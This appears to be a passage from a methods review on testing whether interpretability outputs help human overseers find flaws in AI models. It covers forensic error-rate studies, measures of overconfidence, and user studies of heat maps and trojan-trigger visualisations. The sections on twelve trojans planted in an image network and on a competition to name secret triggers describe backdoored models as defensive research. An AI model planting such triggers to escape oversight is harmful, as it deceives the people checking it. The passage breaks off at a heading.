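In a study of palm prints, 49 of 197 examiners left more than half of their items blank. Examiners employed outside the United States made up 19% of the 197 but 29% of those 49, and they also made a disproportionate share of the false matches. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not. This is at best suggestive evidence that examiners from more error-prone groups were more likely to leave most of their items blank.

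To show how large the bias could be, Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study like the one on bullets. In the simulation, 18% of the answers were missing, and examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The observed rate of false matches was 0.7%, as in the real study, but the true rate was 3.6%. They later reanalysed the palm-print data in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) and concluded that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or more than 28% if inconclusive answers count as missing.

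These figures show only what could have happened. In the data that Monson and colleagues released, which was only part of the total, all the false matches came from examiners with no missing answers, and Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge that their simulation doesn't fit this. Every examiner in the released data had answered either everything or exactly half, which looks more like some examiners returning only one of two parcels than like examiners avoiding hard comparisons.

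Researchers who run such studies usually say that answers are missing because examiners are busy. Khan and Carriquiry respond that busy people may do the easy items first. That objection has less force when participants can't choose which items to do first. Hicklin and colleagues write that they fixed the order of the samples in the handwriting study so that even the first half was representative in difficulty. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the 2025 fingerprint study also prevented examiners from skipping or reordering pairs. Some participants still stopped early, and about 9% of the planned answers are missing. Even with a fixed order, weaker examiners could still give up sooner than others.

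Cuellar and colleagues consider flaws like these so serious that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, reply that a single flaw doesn't necessarily prevent a study from contributing to the evidence, provided that the research as a whole avoids it. They agree that firearms research so far has not. Their position seems more useful for a young field like the testing of interpretability outputs, where no early study will be free of flaws. But it works only if different studies have different flaws, since ten studies that all recruit interpretability enthusiasts are not much better than one.

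Relying on volunteers biases a comparison of two conditions less than an estimate of an error rate, because researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the tool. Missing answers can still bias the comparison. Suppose feature labels take so long to read that people who have them give up on the hardest models, while people without them finish everything. The labels will then appear to improve accuracy. Excluding participants can have the same effect. If researchers remove everyone who misunderstood a confusing tool, they remove part of the evidence against it. They should test comprehension before assigning people to conditions, then analyze everyone in their assigned group.

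The simplest protection against missing data is to calculate the results under the best and worst assumptions about the missing answers. Suppose participants should have given 500 verdicts on clean models but gave only 450, and flagged 45 of those models. The observed false-alarm rate is 10%. If none of the missing verdicts would have been false alarms, the rate would be 9%, and if all of them would have been, it would be 19%. If a tool still looks better when researchers count its missing answers as wrong and the comparison group's as correct, missing data can't explain the benefit. Few studies with many missing answers will pass such a strict test, which is a good reason to pay participants for finishing.

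### What an interpretability study should report

- The smallest gain in d' that the researchers consider worthwhile, the sample size they calculated from it, and the assumptions about how much people and flaws vary.
- The number of people, of different flaws and of different clean models, alongside the number of judgments.
- For each condition, a table of how many flawed and clean models participants flagged, passed, called inconclusive or left unanswered, with separate rows for each flaw.
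- The gain in d' with a confidence interval that treats both people and models as samples. If the researchers claim that the tool doesn't help, they should add the equivalence test.
- The upper limit as well as the observed rate wherever there were no errors.
- How many people the researchers invited, how many started, how many finished and how many they excluded, with reasons, for each condition.
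- The errors of each participant, and the main result without the participant who made the most.
- The preregistered plan and every departure from it.
- The anonymised answers themselves. Khan and Carriquiry ask for every item assigned to every participant, including those without an answer, with codes that show which participants judged the same item. Other researchers can then apply a different rule for inconclusive or missing answers and see whether the conclusion changes.

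## Measuring overconfidence

An overseer who feels sure that a model is sound will stop examining it, and a manager who hears this certainty is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. An interpretability output that makes people more confident but no more accurate can therefore do harm even if their verdicts stay the same, because with more doubt someone might have kept checking and caught an error.

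Confidence can rise without accuracy because an output looks like evidence and takes effort to read. People feel they have checked the model, even if the output contained nothing about its flaw. They also tend to approve of outputs that agree with them, and these outputs make them surer of what they already believed. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this tendency "explanation confirmation bias" and admit to it themselves. While preparing attribution maps for their study, they thought well of a map if it highlighted the words they would have highlighted.

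People who feel sure are also harder to correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles and then showed them an AI system's answer. When students disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, but 36% of the time if they had rated it at 5.

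### Four measures on one small data set

Experimenters should ask overseers how confident they are that each verdict is right, as a probability from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Suppose an overseer judges 20 models without feature labels and gets 14 right.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 |

The simplest measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. An overseer with a mean confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 70% is overconfident by 5 percentage points.

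A calibration curve plots the share of right verdicts at each level of confidence. Here the overseer is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence and 80% of the time at 80%, but also only 80% of the time at 100%, so the overseer is overconfident only when certain. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in people who answered yes/no reasoning questions. Their mean confidence was only 4 points higher than their accuracy (70% against 66%). They were right 54% of the time when they thought they were guessing, but only 81% of the time when they were 100% sure.

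The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Each verdict adds to the total the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict at 60% confidence adds 0.16, and a wrong verdict at 100% adds 1. The 20 verdicts add up to 4.2, so the score, which is the average, is 0.21. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

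Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right verdicts from one's wrong ones. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) measures it by subtracting mean confidence in wrong answers from mean confidence in right ones, which gives 7 points in the example. The other common measure is the area under an ROC curve that uses confidence to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. This area is 0.62 in the example, and 0.5 would mean that the overseer's confidence was uninformative.

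Now suppose the overseer gets feature labels and reaches the same verdicts. One kind of label makes the overseer more confident in every verdict, raising 60% confidence to 75% and 80% to 90%. Another kind makes the overseer completely certain of half the verdicts that were at 60% confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

| | Without labels | Surer of everything | Certain of half the doubtful verdicts |
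|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Gap | +5 | +15 | +15 |
| Right when 100% sure | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Confidence when right minus when wrong | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Both kinds of label produce the same overconfidence gap, but one does more harm. With the first kind, the overseer is more confident in every verdict but still knows which ones are least certain, so a colleague can recheck those first. With the second kind, the overseer is completely certain of three of the six wrong verdicts, so a colleague who rechecked only the doubtful ones would miss those three.

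#### What a change of threshold distorts

A tool may simply make people more willing to say they are sure. That alone changes the gap, the calibration curve, the Brier score and the difference between confidence when right and when wrong. It does not change the area under the curve as long as the verdicts stay in the same order from least to most confident.

The threshold for flagging a model (c) causes a different distortion. Take an overseer with a d' of 1.1 who judges equal numbers of flawed and clean models. If c moves from 0 to +1, accuracy falls from 71% to 63%. If the overseer's confidence stays the same, overconfidence rises by 8 points, even though the overseer tells the models apart as well as before. The area under the curve falls less, from 0.68 to 0.65, if confidence depends on how far the overseer's suspicion lies from the threshold. But the area rises with d', reaching 0.80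 at a d' of 2, so a tool that helps people detect flaws will also seem to improve their self-knowledge. A study should therefore report d' and c beside any measure of confidence.

The area also needs many verdicts from each person, because it is undefined for anyone who gets everything right or everything wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which used a six-question test, had to leave out 64 of the 144 people in one group for this reason.

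### Confidence with and without explanations

Cohen and colleagues measured participants' confidence in stages. The 27 participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a text written by a language model. They could revise their answer and confidence each time.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
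| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the answer, but they became more confident only after seeing the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. This pattern is worrying, but the study has weaknesses. With 27 participants, it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the explanation. Nobody looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from just looking again. A confidence rating of 3.81 out of 5 also isn't a probability, so the data can't show whether participants were overconfident or only less underconfident than before.

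Sun and colleagues avoided the last two problems by asking for probabilities and letting a control group revise without help. Seeing a language model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised confidence more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw how confident the model was. The participants saw no explanations, but the design would work well for testing heat maps or feature labels.

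In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a language model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

AI auditors may have the same weakness. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge the predictions of an energy-forecasting model, sometimes with a plain-language account of its SHAP values. The accounts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and a placebo text raised confidence too. When the forecasting model received abnormal inputs, the accounts made the auditors worse at flagging its unreliable predictions. In the first of the five experiments, however, most of the rise in confidence came from the raw SHAP values and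 performance figures, which raised it from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5. Adding the text raised it only to 3.92, and this further increase could be due to chance.

Explanations don't always inflate confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people in a preregistered experiment on predicting incomes and school results. Explanations didn't change accuracy or how closely confidence tracked it, but they made people follow the AI more often, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have restrained their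 confidence, but real overseers seldom get such feedback.

### Preference and trust against performance

Pafla and colleagues compared several attribution maps and written explanations with no explanation at all. Each of the 136 participants judged whether eight answers from an AI system were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. People who trusted the system more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26). People's confidence in individual verdicts had a slight positive correlation with being right (+0.15). People did best with the maps they rated least helpful, judging 81% of answers correctly, against 79% for people who saw the same answers without any explanation, but the differences between conditions were not significant.

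A difference in threshold could explain why participants who trusted the system less scored better, even if distrust didn't sharpen their judgment. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. If rejecting an answer counts as a flag, the pooled figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.66 and a threshold (c) of +0.78. Half the answers were wrong, so this threshold was too high, and anyone who trusted the system less and rejected more answers would have scored better. With the same d' and a c of 0, accuracy would have risen from 73% to 80%. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, accuracy would have been 93% at the original threshold and 80% at the lower one, so people who trusted the system more would have scored better. The study does show that satisfaction can't replace a measurement of performance.

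#### What people would give up for explanations

*HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 small studies with a total of 950 people. Two of the methods produce heat maps, and two match parts of the image to prototypes, which are patches of training images that the model treats as typical of a class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

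In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With GradCAM heat maps on bird photographs, they believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. If disbelief counts as flagging an error, d' is only about 0.15. In another task, people saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. With the same kind of map, they picked correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

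The participants still wanted explanations. They said they would choose a model without explanations over the one they had just used only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Suppose the model with explanations is right 80% of the time and the one without is right 90.9% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the model with explanations makes 109 more errors, so people would have to use the explanations to catch at least that many. At the rates for GradCAM and birds, they would disbelieve 66 of the 200 wrong predictions, but also 221 of the 800 right ones. Bird experts who could see the species names would surely do better. The question was also hypothetical, and people may want explanations for other reasons, such as to contest a decision.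 But their preference isn't evidence that the explanations help them find errors.

People sometimes do perform better with the explanations they like. When Cohen and colleagues switched from visual puzzles to questions from a law school admission test, written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Participants agreed with more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also rated these explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. Even with these explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

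### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the classic work by Rozenblit and Keil, in which participants felt they knew how zippers and bicycles work but lost confidence when asked for a detailed explanation. It also cites a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which users who were given explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

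The HIVE participants rated their understanding of the method they had used at 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task. Once they learned their scores, the average fell to 3.5. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. Doing the task had not corrected their impression, because they couldn't tell how badly they had done until they saw their scores.

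*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) comes closer to a test with planted flaws. The researchers took a system that answers questions about pictures and limited its abilities by manipulating its input. They then tested whether written explanations helped people diagnose the limitation. Even in this simple case, participants had trouble judging accurately what the system could do.

Expertise may offer some protection against overconfidence. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports a study in which AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more prone to unfounded satisfaction. But *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which people with and without an AI background put unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers. Researchers studying interpretability tools should ask participants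 to predict what the model will do with new inputs, and compare their accuracy with how well they say they understand the model.

### What forensic examiners believe about error

Fingerprint examiners developed a similar illusion over decades. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014), in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, recall claims that the method was "infallible" or had a "zero error rate" so long as an experienced examiner applied it properly. Under that condition, any mistake could be blamed on the examiner instead of the method, including the errors that later studies found. Supporters of an interpretability tool could likewise blame each failure on someone who misread the output.

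Overconfidence among forensic experts has done serious harm. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Ray Krone, whom a US court sentenced to death for murder in 1992. One expert called the bite marks on the victim an "excellent match" to his teeth, and another called them a "definite match". DNA evidence cleared Krone after he had spent more than a decade in prison.

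Murrie, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science*, surveyed 183 forensic analysts about errors in their own fields. The analysts thought that all errors were rare and that false positives were even rarer than misses. Most couldn't say where the error rates in their field were documented. For fields such as fingerprints and firearms, some thought false positives were impossible, while others put the rate at 50%.

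In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) asked 79 firearms examiners how often examiners in their field declare a false match. More than a third gave no estimate. The median among the rest was 1%, which is plausible, since the bullet study by Monson and colleagues found a rate of 0.7% or 2.0%, depending on whether inconclusive answers stay in the total. The typical examiner therefore wasn't clearly overconfident about the field. But the estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, and only 30 of the 79 examiners named any study of error rates.

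About 95% of respondents to another question said the colleague who checks their conclusions rarely or never disagrees. Such agreement is weak evidence that the conclusions are right unless the colleague checks them without knowing what they were. Agreement would give the same false reassurance to overseers who discuss a heat map before giving separate verdicts.

### Remedies

#### Feedback on known cases

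Feedback is the best-supported way to reduce overconfidence. Rath and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people answered 35 general knowledge questions. Those who learned how they had done on the first five were less overconfident on the other 30. A later study found that feedback after each trial changes how much evidence people require before they say they are sure, but doesn't make them better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. By the measures above, feedback should therefore shrink the gap and leave the area under the curve unchanged. Consistent with this, *Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback designed to make people reflect on their own thinking didn't significantly change the area.

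Rath and colleagues tested a fingerprint-matching procedure that gives examiners feedback. Examiners compare a crime-scene print with four prints instead of just the suspect's. The other three come from people known to be innocent, so examiners who choose one learn of their mistake at once. In experiments with 347 undergraduates and then with forensic science students, the procedure made people more overconfident in the matches they declared.

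The likely reason is that four prints are harder to judge than one. People tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), and the extra difficulty may have outweighed the benefit of the feedback. A programming error had also given the two groups in the first experiment slightly different instructions for the confidence scale. The result is a reason not to make a task harder in order to provide feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback fails in general. The hard-easy effect is also a reason to compare confidence with and without a tool on the same models.

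In an interpretability study, feedback is safest in a practice round before the test. The practice models should have different flaws from the test models. Both groups should get the same practice, because feedback can also change how readily participants flag flaws.

#### Asking for confidence before and after the output

If overseers give a verdict and a confidence rating both before and after they see the output, experimenters can tell which verdicts the output changed and where it only raised confidence. A control group should look at the same model twice without the output. There is little evidence that this procedure reduces overconfidence as well as measuring it. Committing to a verdict early could even make overconfidence worse, because the most confident students in the puzzle experiment rarely changed their minds.

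A related idea is to make people engage with an explanation before they decide. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites an experiment in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests requiring people to answer a question such as why the AI's recommendation might be wrong, and cites an experiment in which people handled the AI's errors best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses its review procedure based on what reviewers prefer may therefore reject the most effective one. Forcing people to look for errors could also just make them more willing to report errors, even where there are none, so a test of this approach needs to include models without flaws.

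#### Training on the tool's failures

Overseers could practise on cases where the tool misleads, such as an attribution map that looks just as convincing after someone has randomised the network's weights. So far, the case for this rests mostly on common sense. All the HIVE participants saw one example of an explanation for a wrong prediction before they started, and they still believed most of the wrong predictions. One example was evidently not enough, but the study had no group without it, so we can't tell whether it helped.

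The evidence is better for making the output itself express doubt. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote language models' explanations to open with uncertain wording when the model's internal confidence was low. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A feature label could similarly appear with a score for how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

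## What experiments with attribution maps and visualisations have found

Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups tested whether heat maps, synthetic images and similar outputs help people find faults in models, mostly image classifiers. Most of these experiments lacked flaw-free models, a comparison group without the tool, or both, so readers can seldom work out a false-alarm rate. In some experiments, participants had to find a flaw in a model, while in others they had to notice or correct a single wrong answer.

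### Rejecting a flawed classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

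One normal model served as the baseline. Another had learned to rely on backgrounds, because the researchers had put every Great Pyrenees in its training images in front of snow and every beagle in front of a canyon. Two models were broken, one by random values in its last layer and the other by random labels in its training data. In a fifth condition, the normal model had to classify dog breeds it had never seen.

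Participants firmly rejected the last three models, but mostly because the breed names were wrong, which they could see without a heat map. Only the model that relied on backgrounds was a real test of the maps. The researchers report that participants were unsure about this model and conclude that people don't identify defective models from attributions.

The average ratings, given in an appendix, look better than that for two of the three methods. Gradient maps show how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and SmoothGrad, described earlier, is a less noisy version. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the picture changes step by step from black to the original.

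| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

With the first two methods, people rated the flawed model at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one on a five-point scale. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. The experiment had no group without heat maps, but the Integrated Gradients group can partly serve as one, because if the odd backgrounds alone had made people suspicious, ratings should have fallen there too. Most people also gave a suitable reason, which was that the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected.

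This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one normal model and one model with a background flaw. Adebayo and colleagues published averages and box plots, not the number of people who chose each rating, so readers can't calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates or d'. In the later blinded study of spurious cues, the gap with SmoothGrad was only one point.

### Recognising trojans in synthetic images

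An attribution map can reveal a trojan only if someone has a picture that contains the trigger. Visualisation methods don't need such a picture, so Casper and colleagues tested nine of them on the twelve trojans they had planted in one network. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Another four searched for a patch that produces the trojan's wrong answer when pasted into other pictures. The ninth, SNAFUE, searched a large collection of photographs for natural patches that affect the network much as synthetic ones do.

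For each trojan, each method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

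Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and average accuracy was below 50% with every single method. People who saw all nine methods at once did best, though the difference was not statistically significant. The best result was 49%, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.3 for a choice among eight options. Results varied widely between trojans, and no method helped people recognise the four style trojans, such as the elephant-skin texture. Images of individual neurons helped less than images made for the network's final answer.

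The survey didn't include a clean version of the network, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. No group answered without seeing the images, so the results can only be compared with random guessing, which Casper and colleagues warn can make a method look better than it is. TABOR, one of the patch methods, produced images that looked like random noise, yet people still seemed to pick some style triggers more often than guessing would predict. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others.

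The researchers also chose which class to investigate with each method, using knowledge of the trojans that an overseer wouldn't have. To find the fork trojan, for example, they made images for "cicada". The network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and a trojan could be behind any of them. The trojans, including four extra ones that the researchers kept secret, affected 16 classes. If an overseer looked at images for every class and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaffected ones, they would have 49 false alarms and at most 16 hits.

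The researchers could have used the unaffected classes as clean cases with little extra work, by showing images for some of them and adding "none of these" to the options.

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, performed worse and less consistently than the human participants on the same multiple-choice questions, so it could not readily replace them as judges.

#### The 2024 competition

The competition that followed invited other groups to beat the 49%. The organisers tested four entries on 100 people each with the same kind of question, and again included no clean cases and no group without images. According to Casper and colleagues, one entry, which trained an image generator to produce trigger-like patches, set a new record. Together, the old and new methods have helped people recognise every patch and natural-object trojan, but still not the style trojans.

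The organisers also challenged entrants to name the four secret triggers by any means. This task is closer to real detection work because entrants had no list of options. Five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. All five found the spoon that made the network answer "lawn mower". One entry named boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag", when the real trigger was a potted plant. Networks normally associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so a clean network would produce the same kind of false lead.

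Only two entries named all four triggers, and both compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. One, TextCAVs, needs only a word, such as "carrot", to score how sensitive a network is to that concept. It then lists the concepts that matter much more to the trojaned network than to the ordinary one. The comparison removes most harmless associations, which should reduce false alarms. But it requires a sound network trained for the same task, and an overseer who had one might not need to approve the suspicious one.

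### Describing where a model fails

These experiments all used planted flaws. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) examined naturally occurring ones. It tested two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, that sort a model's errors into groups of similar images. A person is supposed to look at a group and identify what the images have in common, such as stop signs in snow that the model misses.

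Fifteen people looked at 40 groups of images that the two tools had picked out for a model that detects everyday objects. For comparison, they also saw random samples of the model's errors. They wrote 180 descriptions of the kinds of images they thought the model did badly on. To check each description, the researchers collected up to 40 new images that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if this accuracy was below the model's accuracy for the object in general by more than a set margin, such as 20 percentage points.

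People wrote correct descriptions more often for groups from the two tools than for random errors. This is the clearest benefit in any of these experiments, because the comparison was fair and Johnson and colleagues tested every description on new data. Those tests let them tell correct descriptions from incorrect ones without having a list of right answers in advance.

The experiment measured the share of reported flaws that were real. It could not measure a false-alarm rate, because participants had to report a flaw every time. Measuring that rate would have required including groups on which the model does well and letting participants say that nothing was wrong. With 15 participants and one model, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

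Two further results suggest that sensible-looking output is a poor guide to whether such tools work. Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. For example, almost all the photographs in a group might have been taken in snow, even though the model does no worse in snow than elsewhere. People also often described the same group differently, so the result of a review would depend on who did it.

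### Correcting a model's price estimates

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the most faithful explanation possible, the model itself. Their model predicted New York apartment prices by adding $350,000 for each bathroom, $1,000 for each square foot, and so on. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated prices with its help. Some saw the whole calculation and others saw only the result. Both groups received the same predictions, so any difference between them must come from the presentation.

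In the first experiment, ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model's predicted prices for those two were much too high because its calculation doesn't compare the two numbers. The researchers wanted to know how far people would deviate from these predictions.

People who saw a calculation with only two features were better at predicting the model's output. But for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the calculation corrected the model less than people who didn't. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result.

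The outcome in these experiments is a price in dollars, so there are no hits or false alarms, but the ordinary apartments can serve as clean cases. Seeing the calculation didn't keep people closer to the model on these apartments, and people who saw all eight features of the calculation strayed further from the model than the others did. If seeing it had just made people more trusting, they should have stayed closer. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of threshold.

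Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In the third experiment, participants first estimated every price without the model, and seeing the calculation did no harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the calculation no longer made a reliable difference.

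The warning appeared only on apartments where the model was badly wrong. A real warning system would also flag some unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly, and the experiment didn't test how people would react to those. All the large errors came from the same fault, which was how the model valued an extra bathroom. With 3,800 participants, the result is solid for that fault, but it is weak evidence about others.

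### Guessing what the model got wrong

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told 150 online workers that an image classifier had mislabelled a photograph. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the label the classifier had chosen from five options. Some also saw five heat maps made by three methods. The test assumes that people who understand how the classifier works should be able to predict its mistakes.

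| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: correct guesses | 81% | 73% |
| d' | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Second experiment: correct guesses | 73% | 63% |
| d' | 1.8 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment is more convincing because it used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. The d' values come from the formula for choices among several options, so they measure how well people told the real mistake from four random labels. They don't measure detection, because every photograph was misclassified and the workers knew it, so the study has no false-alarm rate.

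The maps reduced correct guesses most where the classifier had confused things that look alike, from 84% to 66% in the second experiment. Correct guesses also fell from 59% to 41% where the classifier had probably relied on the surroundings, such as by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. A heat map should be particularly good at revealing that kind of mistake, though only 18 photographs contained one.

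Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, that heat maps may be a poor format, or that the methods may work badly specifically when the classifier fails. The layout may also have contributed, because workers had to interpret five maps on one page, some of which blacked out most of the photograph.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen) provides the most useful data on how well people judge single answers. Each of 320 lay participants saw 30 photographs, each with a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. About half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest judged dog breeds. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by making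 almost invisible changes to the photograph.

One group saw only the label and confidence. A second group also saw a heat map from GradCAM, and a third also saw one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best supports the label. A fourth group saw a placebo, a map that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier treats as most similar to the image.

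The study included correct answers, so hits and false alarms can both be calculated. The table counts rejecting a label as flagging it and excludes the altered photographs.

| ImageNet | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61% | 14% | 1.34 | +0.39 |
| GradCAM | 59% | 11% | 1.47 | +0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 60% | 13% | 1.37 | +0.42 |
| Placebo map | 60% | 16% | 1.25 | +0.36 |
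| Similar training photographs | 63% | 11% | 1.58 | +0.45 |

| Dog breeds | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 42% | 25% | 0.47 | +0.44 |
| GradCAM | 39% | 22% | 0.50 | +0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 32% | 21% | 0.35 | +0.63 |
| Placebo map | 46% | 29% | 0.46 | +0.33 |
| Similar training photographs | 33% | 20% | 0.39 | +0.63 |

On ImageNet, GradCAM maps raised people's sensitivity (d') by 0.13, and similar training photographs raised it by 0.24. Each d' comes from about 600 judgments by some 30 people, so the standard error of a difference between two of them is at least 0.16, and either gain could be due to chance. When the altered photographs are included, people who saw similar training photographs judged 76% of labels correctly, against about 73% for those who saw GradCAM maps, a statistically significant difference. The training photographs therefore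 helped at least as much as the attribution maps on ImageNet.

For dogs, d' was low in every group, and the threshold for accepting a label changed more than d' did. Extremal Perturbation and the training photographs made people more willing to accept labels, so they caught fewer mistakes and also raised fewer false alarms. Because two-thirds of the labels in the study were wrong, this lowered overall accuracy from 62% with confidence alone to 57% with either output. Nguyen and colleagues describe visual explanations as harmful for this task.

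The researchers also estimated how accurate people would be on the natural mix of labels, most of which are right. The group shown similar dog photographs had the highest estimate, 83%, although it had been among the worst in the experiment itself. Little had changed except the base rate, which also makes heat maps look good on ImageNet. There, the estimate rises from 85% with confidence alone to as much as 89% with heat maps. But the placebo map, which contains no information about the classifier, also did better than confidence alone. At least part of the gain must therefore come from people accepting more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right.

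Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw training photographs were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM maps were right 68% of the time. Nguyen's team calls the photographs significantly more useful to experts, but these figures come from only 330 judgments. Even if each judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +18 percentage points.

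The study also tested three automatic measures of heat-map quality, which check whether a map highlights the object that a person has marked in the photograph. Their correlation with people's accuracy was never above 0.22 and was sometimes slightly negative, so they can't replace human participants, at least on this task.

### An ideal explanation that people couldn't use

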